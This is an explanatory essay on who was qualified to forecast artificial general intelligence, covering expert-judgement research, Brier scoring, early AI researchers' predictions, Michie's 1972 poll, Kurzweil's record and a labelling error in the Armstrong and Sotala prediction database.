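# Who Was Qualified to Forecast Artificial General Intelligence in the 2010s, and How Reliable AI Researchers Proved

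## What makes a forecast of AGI expert, and how forecasts are scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Researchers have predicted when it will arrive since the 1950s, and a forecast of that date is called a timeline. During the 2010s, philosophers, AI researchers and forecasting specialists disagreed as much about whose timelines deserved any weight as about the dates themselves. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) collected forecasts from 352 machine learning authors for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and asked in the same paper, "Why think AI experts have any ability to foresee AI progress?"

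People claimed to be worth listening to about AGI on three grounds. Some built the technology, so they knew what current systems could do, which ideas had failed and what the laboratories would try next. Some studied it from another discipline. A philosopher may have thought harder than any engineer about what "human-level" means, and an economist knows how slowly earlier inventions spread. Others had a record of accurate forecasts, on any subject. The best known are superforecasters, generalists whose forecasts on short-range questions about politics and economics have proved accurate.

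An episode from computer chess is a reason not to take the builders' claim for granted, even though it sounds the most natural. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. *When Will AI Be Created?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives the answers. One participant named 1997, the right year. Thirteen named years from 1992 to 1995, twenty-eight named years from 1998 to 2056 (eleven of them 2010 or later), and one said never. Chess programs had by then improved at a regular pace for two decades, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted the date almost exactly by extending that trend. This is only one poll, though, and people retell successful trend forecasts more often than failed ones.

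### When expert judgement works

The people in this debate took their theory of expertise from psychology, where researchers disagreed about how well experts perform. Decision researchers repeatedly found that experts made serious mistakes, while cognitive scientists found that they outperformed novices at nearly everything. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that each group had generalised from the experts it happened to study. Decision researchers had studied clinical psychologists and others who judge behaviour, while cognitive scientists had studied physicists and others who work with static material. Shanteau argued that competence requires knowledge, certain psychological traits, cognitive skill, good decision strategies and a suitable task, and that earlier research had paid too little attention to the task.

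Shanteau's review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some parts of their work and poorly at others.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposing positions on expert intuition but largely agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually considered only one plan and usually needed no other. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army and felt sure he understood each one, but later learned from their training results that the assessments had almost no value. The two agreed that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind something the expert has learned. This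 requires an environment with reliable cues and a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. People who lack these conditions still have intuitions that feel just as convincing, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

Kahneman and Klein's bleakest example was a long study by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, in which experts forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They concluded that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible", which goes further than the data. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that the "long-term" forecasts Tetlock had scored by 2005 were mostly for three to five years ahead, and that their accuracy had fallen less far towards chance than people often suppose. We can only guess whether Tetlock's result also holds for forecasts of technology thirty years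 ahead.

### The conditions applied to AGI

AGI forecasting fails most of the conditions, some worse than others. The simplest is repetition. An experienced nurse has seen many sick infants, and a chess master has seen tens of thousands of patterns, but AGI arrives only once, so nobody could have learned the signs from earlier arrivals.

AI researchers also lack the feedback they would need to become skilled at forecasting AGI. They get excellent feedback on building systems, because an experiment works or it doesn't, and they usually find out within days or weeks. But a researcher who makes a forecast thirty years out may learn nothing about its accuracy before retirement. Kahneman worried about the same combination in financial analysts and psychotherapists, who gain confidence from short-range tasks and carry it over to long-range judgements where the feedback is "delayed, sparse, and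 ambiguous". Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill fractionated expertise, and they think it is the rule in the professions. If they are right, a researcher could have a brilliant record in AI but no skill at predicting when AGI will arrive, and would have no way to feel the difference.

Shanteau also found that experts did better when their subject was static and when they judged things rather than behaviour. AI changes from year to year, and the pace of progress depends partly on people's decisions. MIRI's list of events that could change when AGI arrives includes both a growing reluctance to build machines more powerful than their makers and a "Sputnik moment" that starts a race between governments.

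It is harder to say whether AI progress is regular enough to learn from. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish grind, which is progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight, which is progress that depends on a new idea. Managers predict grind tolerably well. Insight is harder to predict, as a story that MIRI repeats about the mathematician David Hilbert suggests. In the early 1920s Hilbert reportedly told an audience that probably all of them would see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that √2 to the power √2 is transcendental (the root of no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). But Kusmin proved the transcendence result a few years later, Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when MIRI retold the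 story in 2013.

Grace and colleagues accept that single breakthroughs are unpredictable but reply that their combined effect may be predictable. Computer hardware, genomics and solar energy have all improved with impressive regularity over long periods, and so has AI performance in some games and in computer vision. This is a fair reply, and it would justify forecasts that extend a trend, provided somebody can show which level on the trend amounts to AGI. Most forecasts that predict AI for the year computers match the brain's speed omit that step.

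Decomposition is the condition that forecasters can do most about. They can split the question into the growth of computing power, its cost, and the amount of computing that a human-level program would need, then estimate each part and check some of the parts against data. The amount of computing needed tends to matter most, but it is also the part with the least data. When Armstrong and Sotala applied Shanteau's list to predictions of AGI dates, the only condition clearly met was that people expect errors, which takes no effort from forecasters.

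This doesn't make outsiders better forecasters than the people who build AI, because philosophers and superforecasters haven't seen AGI arrive either. Armstrong and Sotala add that an outsider's bare opinion gives readers no initial reason to trust it, so they should weigh only the argument and ask whether it would persuade them if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition, which they treat as a form of recognition. A researcher who extends a measured trend or builds a model with stated assumptions isn't relying on recognition, so the conditions apply only to assumptions chosen by gut feeling. Forecasts of AGI dates usually include some.

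### AGI, HLMI and the median date

Surveys rarely use the term AGI and mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI at or above human level, though the exact definition varies between surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom's survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, defined it as a machine able to practise most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition, under which HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Machines could meet the first definition years or decades before the second. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents instead about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

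Even when researchers are asked the same question, they may understand it differently. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), from AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on AI timelines, cites two researchers whom the interviewer Alexander Kruel had asked about AI "roughly as good as humans". Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly human principles, regardless of what it can do. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could perform around 80% of human jobs. Both had space to explain this, but a brief survey would have recorded at least one of them as answering a question he had not answered.

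"Median forecast" can mean two things. One person's median is the year by which they give AGI a 50% chance, so someone with a median of 2050 may still think it could arrive by 2030 or after 2100. A group's median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked. Headline figures often combine the two by reporting the middle of the respondents' 50% years. People who predict AI by some date without giving a probability may mean that it is more likely than not by then, or that it is almost certain.

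### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters who attach probabilities to their forecasts show how sure they are, so they can be scored over many questions. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather in this way and found that it rained only half the time when the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more.

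Good calibration is not enough, because it comes cheap. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing special. Brier's own score also rewards a forecaster for telling likely events from unlikely ones. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions it is the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. As an example, three forecasters answer three invented questions. One is careful, one always says 50%, and one leans the same way as the careful forecaster but always claims certainty.

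| Question | Outcome | Careful forecaster | Always 50% | Always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | happened (1) | 90%: gap² = 0.01 | 0.25 | 100%: 0 |
| B | did not happen (0) | 70%: gap² = 0.49 | 0.25 | 100%: 1 |
| C | did not happen (0) | 20%: gap² = 0.04 | 0.25 | 0%: 0 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.18** | **0.25** | **0.33** |

The forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The certain one calls two questions out of three correctly and still does worse than that, because the squaring makes a confident miss so expensive. (Brier summed the gaps over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 and always saying 50% scores 0.5 on it.)

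Squaring also means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces q. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p) and is smallest when q equals p. If the gaps were not squared, the forecaster would minimize the expected penalty by rounding every probability above 50% up to 100%.

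A raw Brier score still depends on how hard the questions were. In *The Brier score and its decomposition*, Kolassa splits it into a penalty for poor calibration, plus the uncertainty of the questions, minus a credit for separating likely events from unlikely ones. In Kolassa's example of 64 forecasts, the score is 0.199. The calibration penalty adds 0.012 and the credit subtracts 0.061, while the uncertainty of the questions, which no forecaster controls, adds 0.249. Comparing AI researchers with outsiders therefore requires scoring both on the same questions, or at least comparing each group with a simple baseline, such as a trend line, scored on the questions that group answered.

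### Substitutes for a score

These scoring methods can't yet be applied to a forecast of AGI for the 2060s, because the outcome is unknown. Even once it is known, a single event will reveal little about a forecaster's skill. Someone who said 50% will score 0.25 whatever happens, and someone who said 90% and proved right may only have been lucky. Forecasts with early dates are also tested first. A forecast of AGI by 1980 has already failed, while a forecast of 2080 will seem plausible for decades even if it was poorly reasoned.

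Old long-range forecasts are often hard to score. Muehlhauser searched for collections of them and found that many were too vague, few stated a confidence level, and most had no baseline for comparison. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would count. Tetlock's later tournaments avoided most of these faults, but most of their questions concerned events only one to six months ahead.

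So people rely on indirect evidence, the best of which comes from nearer milestones. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 narrower achievements, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling book, and their respondents expected 20 of them within ten years. Such forecasts can be checked sooner, and can reveal whether a group is habitually too early or too late. They cannot show whether the group also knows how far the last milestone is from AGI. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring the world "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence, but ultra-intelligence did not follow when such programs arrived. The 32 milestones are also not independent tests, since one unexpected advance in method can bring a dozen of them forward together. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues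 (2026) similarly warn that a forecasting platform's good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on an unprecedented event.

Whether experts agree is weaker evidence, and it is better at showing that forecasts are wrong than that they are right. AI Impacts observes that when individual dates spread over a century, many of them must be badly wrong. The middle of the spread might still be informative, but only if people err independently, so that their errors partly cancel. Researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences can easily share a mistake, and their answers alone would not show whether close agreement came from knowledge or from that mistake.

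Forecasts can also be checked for consistency across wordings, without waiting to see what happens. A survey can ask one group for the year in which HLMI becomes 50% likely, and ask another group how likely HLMI is by a fixed year. Both versions should imply the same probabilities over time, and if they don't, at least one set of answers is wrong. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since a respondent who answers 2050 to every question is consistent, but AI researchers' forecasts have been inconsistent. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 edition of the survey, the median date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the median for HLMI. They explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the 2016 wording, at least, asked only whether such machines could be built, and since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines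 that do every task better and more cheaply should already be able to do every occupation.

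## The forecasts of the 1950s to 1970s and Michie's poll

Arguments against relying on AI researchers' forecasts of AI usually begin with a few statements the field's founders made between 1955 and 1970. Critics in the 2010s cited these statements to show that experts had promised human-level machines within a generation or less and had been badly wrong. Muehlhauser (2016) checked many of the original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and found that people often exaggerate how much the best-known forecasts promised.

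### What the founders predicted

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in a document that introduced the term "artificial intelligence". They planned for ten men to spend two months trying to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if the right scientists worked together for a summer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge this very wrong, since all the tasks proved much harder than expected and remained unfinished in 2014. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought". The proposal shows that the founders misjudged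 the difficulty, but it is little evidence of their timelines, because it gave no date for human-level AI and predicted progress on as few as one of the problems.

Armstrong and colleagues also think that a careful observer in 1955 would have trusted the proposal. Its authors had built working computers and had a record of breaking hard problems into simple models. Computers were already doing mathematics that only gifted people could do, and nobody yet knew that parsing an English sentence would be harder for them. There was some reason for doubt even then. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

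Herbert Simon made more specific forecasts. In a 1957 talk, published with Allen Newell the next year, he made four for the coming decade. The best known, as quoted in *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry in AGIRecord's online list of AGI forecasts, was that a computer would be "the world's chess champion" within ten years, provided the rules let it compete. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, about forty years after the talk. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a review for *Science* the following month, McCarthy called the victory the culmination of 22 years of engineering, which would mean that the successful effort began after Simon's deadline. Another of the four forecasts was that a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value", which is too vague to score without first agreeing on which critics count.

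Simon's most quoted forecast is that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser found it in a text from 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. The forecast failed on either date. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had anything like HLMI in mind, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and some face-to-face services. But a person can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine does better, as long as the machine's lead is even bigger in other jobs. Simon also made the claim about machines' abilities "technologically" and the claim about comparative advantage "economically", so the second softens his forecast about jobs without changing his forecast about what machines could do.

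In 1961, when he was 33, Minsky said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He died in 2016 without seeing this happen, but because he had said only "may", his statement was not strictly false. In 1967 he wrote more firmly that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast failed in the 1990s.

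Between 1962 and 1970, I. J. Good pushed his forecast back by sixteen years. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

### The disputed quotation of 1970

The most extravagant forecast appeared in the 20 November 1970 issue of *Life*, in an article about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach (1970) reported Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. No such machine existed by 1978.

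Minsky denied saying it. According to evidence Muehlhauser collected, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotes were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as fit to explore the Moon for months at a time, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

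This doesn't prove that Minsky never said it, since Muehlhauser had not found a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later recalled sharing McCarthy's view that AI might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it dates from 1981. Darrach also reported that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable somewhat wishful and commonly asked for fifteen years, which would also have been wrong. Still, a disputed quotation from an unreliable article is poor evidence of a failed expert forecast, and the sentence Minsky wrote in 1967 is a better example of one.

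### How widespread the optimism was

Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some of the earliest researchers thought that something like HLMI might need only a couple of decades of work, partly because they believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. They paid little attention to brilliant chess players who were otherwise unexceptional. They also expected to learn how people think within a matter of years.

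Other researchers were unconvinced. Shannon had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, but by 1961 he suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that existed. Two years later he wrote that the problem of machines outsmarting people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, spoke on the same 1961 panel and began by saying he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". When Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait.

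Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed HLMI as a medium-term prospect. AI boomed again in the early 1980s. He thinks the excitement was mainly about expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions in one narrow field, though people sometimes count the boom as a second round of failed promises about human-level machines. Senior researchers were wary even of expert systems, and in 1984 they introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn colleagues what might follow if expectations ran too high.

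We can't tell from histories what share of researchers agreed with Simon, because the vast majority of early publications gave no timeline. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. An opinion poll avoids this problem because it includes people who would not otherwise have volunteered a date.

### Michie's poll

Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). Respondents estimated how many years would pass before there was a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question from before 2005. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post on behalf of Kaj Sotala, gives counts of the answers,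 which total 63.

| Years from 1972 | Answers | Share | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% | – |
| 10 | 1 | 2% | Wrong since 1982 |
| 20 | 16 | 25% | Wrong since 1992 |
| 50 | 20 | 32% | Too early, since 2022 passed without it |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% | Right, if it arrives at all |

Only 17 of the 63, or 27%, expected adult-level AI within twenty years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong. The median answer was fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. AI researchers evidently did not predict every year after Dartmouth that AI was twenty years away.

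The median is less precise than it looks, because the poll seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years. If everyone picked the nearest option, an answer of 50 could stand for anything above 35 years, and the middle respondent's real date could be as early as 2007. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie's article gives few details about the method and leaves it unclear whether he ran the poll, so we can't tell how well the 67 respondents represented their field. Michie himself wrote that such predictions lacked an objective basis and that one could only record samples of subjective opinion.

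As of 2026, the answers look fairly accurate. AI systems now do a good deal of programming and mathematics at or above professional level, and whether that amounts to adult human intelligence depends on the definition. If it does, the people who chose fifty years missed by about four. If it doesn't, their error is still growing, but they did far better than Simon or Minsky. They may even prove more accurate than later researchers, since a 2012 survey with a thirty-year median points to 2042, and the 1972 median will have been closer if adult-level AI arrives before 2032. Some of that would be luck, because fifty was a round number on a short list of options. The 26 who chose "more than 50" also ran little risk, because any arrival date after 2022 makes their answer right.

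Any judgment of early researchers therefore depends heavily on whether it uses the quotations or the poll. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the two. The prediction database, a collection of published statements about AI's future, has six dated forecasts from before 1980, and all six predict AI sooner than the database's overall median of 30 years. If early and late forecasts came from the same distribution, the chance of that would be one half to the sixth power, or about 1.6%. So the people who published early forecasts were unusually optimistic, but there were only six of them, compared with Michie's 63 respondents. The post on Sotala's behalf also suggests that mainstream experts are more pessimistic than those who choose to publish a date, though it notes that this rests on a single data point.

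Timing could explain part of the gap, though. Most of the famous forecasts date from 1957 to 1970, but Michie's respondents answered in 1972, after sixteen years of research since Dartmouth had failed to produce human-level AI. Some of them may have agreed with Simon in 1960. By the early 1970s caution was common in print as well. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) described machines as "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought. The poll is good evidence that AI researchers as a group weren't permanently over-optimistic, but it doesn't show whether they were over-optimistic in 1960.

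### Dreyfus, the outsider

The best-known early critic of the optimism was an outsider, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. According to Brey (2001), the research organisation RAND hired him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate its new AI programme, which Newell and Simon headed. Dreyfus's report compared their field to alchemy, and Newell and Simon vigorously criticised it.

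Dreyfus (1965) argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that people process information in three ways that programs could not: they use things at the fringe of their attention, tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four types and thought that two of them needed none of these abilities, so programmers could handle them. Significant progress on the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example.

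Armstrong and colleagues find much of what Dreyfus wrote in 1965 astonishingly prescient, and they credit him with being right for the right reasons. Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and he described a cycle in which early success led to lofty claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He also saw that ambiguous language would be a serious obstacle, that people rely on context, and that they recognise objects largely through unconscious processes.

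He took the argument too far. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for what computers could do, that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think of "non-digital automata". By 2014, as Armstrong and colleagues note, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably, and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of ambiguity. Language models, which also run on digital computers, have since gone much further.

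Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more charitably. He thinks that when Dreyfus said something was impossible for a "digital computer", he often meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s, and other writers of the time used the term just as loosely. This reading makes some of Dreyfus's claims easier to defend, but it fits less well with his demand for computers of an entirely different sort or his appeal to non-digital machines. Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of his day but wrong to think that the hardware had to change too.

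It would have been hard to know this in 1965. Dreyfus had no background in AI, he contradicted people who did, and he supported his claims mainly with his own judgement. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that by any reasonable measure the Dartmouth proposal should have been more reliable than Dreyfus. The historian Daniel Crevier thought that AI researchers might have acted on some of Dreyfus's suggestions much earlier if he had been less aggressive. AI researchers were harsh in return. Seymour Papert of MIT began his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, by saying that Dreyfus had "revived the old game of generating curious arguments" about AI. Muehlhauser found that AI researchers mostly ignored the report and that those who responded often misrepresented it. He guesses that if he had studied the question for more than forty hours in the late 1960s, he would have ended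 up closer to Shannon and Pierce than to Simon and Minsky, but he admits that he can't read Dreyfus without hindsight.

People remember Dreyfus because so much of what he wrote came true, so he is not representative of outsiders. The librarian Mortimer Taube attacked AI four years before Dreyfus did. He argued that machine intelligence conflicts with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but didn't explain why the theorem wouldn't also rule out intelligent brains. Muehlhauser gave up on Taube's book after four chapters. Armstrong and colleagues expect most outsiders' predictions to be wrong and think that blindly accepting them in 1965 would also have been a mistake. They would have asked computer scientists only to admit that Dreyfus might be right about some things and to watch whether the cycle of excitement and disappointment he described continued.

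### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Dreyfus and the founders each made only a few forecasts, which makes it hard to separate skill from luck, but Ray Kurzweil made enough to score. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* included many predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues broke into 172 statements. Nine volunteers worked through them in random order and counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 assessments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false". The volunteers could not classify the other 11%.

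Armstrong and colleagues call the 42% success rate impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. But they had no baseline to compare it with, and they admit it is very difficult to judge in hindsight how obvious a prediction was. One volunteer supplied 172 of the 531 assessments, although averaging the results by volunteer changed them by only about one percentage point. A separate group, working without random order or blinding, was harsher, rating 57% of the predictions false or weakly false.

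Kurzweil judged 102 of 108 of his own predictions correct (94%) by one count and 127 of 147 (86%) by another. Armstrong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that he makes poor use of feedback. His successes came mostly from assuming that computing would keep improving exponentially, so they advise readers to give that model more weight than his personal judgement.

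## The database of 95 predictions and its spreadsheet error

Kurzweil's record alone can't show whether AI researchers in general foresee AI better than journalists or philosophers do. That takes forecasts from many people. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for them, and the two collected 257 statements about AI's future made between 1950 and 2012. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute analysed the collection in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They reported that experts' dates for human-level AI looked just like non-experts' dates, and concluded that nobody seemed to be an expert on the question. Four years later, their comparison turned out not to have been between experts and non-experts.

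### From 257 statements to 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala defined "prediction" broadly enough to include the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 of the 257 statements implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong (2012) says in *AI timeline predictions* that very few of those gave a year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. Some gave a range, some reported a survey, and some concerned childlike or superintelligent machines. To compare them, Armstrong reduced each to a single "median" year.

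In 1970, I. J. Good forecast an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Armstrong used the midpoint of a range, so he recorded 1984 to 2004 as 1994. Good meant a machine far beyond human ability, which should arrive later than a human-level one, but Armstrong did not adjust such dates. The list had few forecasts of either subhuman or superhuman AI, and about as many of one as the other. Each survey counted as one forecast, that of its median respondent, so Michie's 63 computer scientists had no more weight than a single journalist.

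Phrases like "within thirty years" required judging whether the speaker meant a range or a deadline. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that under these rules "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong published the collection both with and without his own medians and asked readers to try their own. He noted that the list included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he had counted as a non-expert's and no longer stood by.

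AI Impacts later redid much of this work. It removed survey summaries, duplicates, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't really about general AI, then added a few that the original search had missed, which left 65 predictions. For each, it recorded the earliest year by which the person seemed to think AI more likely than not. The median moved only from 2030 to 2037 despite the different rules, so it doesn't depend much on Armstrong's judgement calls, though any single entry might. The mean moved from 2040 to 2067 because a few very distant dates dominate it.

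### What Armstrong and Sotala found

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven were after 2100. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2014 and reported that, excluding those seven, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

The two groups also predicted similar waits for AI. Of the 62 "expert" predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, most of them made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s, and their waits followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala accepted that experts might still be more accurate than non-experts, but suspected that both groups arrived at their dates through similar psychological processes.

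They examined two popular explanations of what those routes might be. One is that forecasters choose dates about twenty years away because that is soon enough to earn them credit for working on something that will matter, but far enough away that they will have retired before anyone can show the date was wrong. The other is the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death.

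AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to Pattie Maes of MIT. She looked up people who had publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the person would turn seventy. The two reportedly matched every time. Nobody kept the data, and the story comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks by way of Kevin Kelly, the magazine editor who named the law.

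Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy he could estimate. Twelve of them (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. The predictions barely cluster there, since a ten-year window would contain 17% of them by chance if the gaps between AI and death were spread evenly over sixty years. In an earlier version with 37 people, some expected AI four decades before their expected death and others five decades after it.

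If the law held, the predicted wait would also shrink steadily with age, from about fifty years for a thirty-year-old to about ten for a seventy-year-old. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is practically zero. These tests count against the idea that AI forecasters mainly predict what they hope to live to see. Maes may still have been right about uploading, which would save a person from death much more directly than human-level AI would.

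### The misread column

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) reports noticing that the 2012 paper compared experts with non-experts, but that its published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. She was using the data for other work at AI Impacts, and thinks she may have been looking for that column to repeat the comparison on her cleaned-up version.

The spreadsheet did have eight columns for how each forecaster had reached a date, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument, or an extrapolated trend. As far as Grace could tell, the column headed "expert authority" covered both experts who gave a date on intuition alone and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. It applied to 62 of the 95 predictions and not to the other 33, which exactly matched the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. No other column was a plausible source for those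 counts.

So the "expert" group contained experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who deferred to experts, while the "non-expert" group included experts who did give reasons. Brooks, Kurzweil, Good, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups, because they had argued for a date once and simply stated one another time. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were listed as "non-experts", and Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article about Shakey, was listed as an "expert".

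Sotala confirmed the error in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong agreed. Because of a misunderstanding, the paper had used Sotala's data codes with a different meaning from the one he intended. The two had misunderstood each other before, when Armstrong initially wrote that the database lacked the predictors' ages, which were in a file he hadn't been looking at. Sotala was embarrassed by the coding error but pointed out that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

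Grace thought the mistake left the comparison too muddled to support many conclusions about experts, even though the labels weren't random. She counted only about ten entries that looked plainly misplaced, and people who appeared on both sides made up little more than a tenth of the data. The comparison did accidentally show that forecasts resting on authority alone resemble forecasts that come with reasons. This didn't surprise her, because Kurzweil predicts nearly the same date whether or not he mentions computer hardware.

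Even with correct labels, similar answers from experts and laypeople would have been weak evidence against the experts because, as AI Impacts notes, laypeople may get their dates from experts.

### The forecasts regrouped

Nobody reran the original comparison with the experts correctly identified, but Grace and her colleagues had already sorted the predictors in their edited dataset into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. Armstrong used these groups to replace the faulty graph, and Grace published the percentages with her correction. Armstrong gave no counts, but the percentages fit the small numbers in the last column.

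| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 7 and 1 of 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 6 and 5 of 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 7 and 3 of 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 1 and 4 of 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 21 and 13 of 58 |

AGI researchers and futurists were more optimistic than the "others". Predictions published since 2000 show the same pattern. For these, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives medians of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2031 for futurists, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for everyone else.

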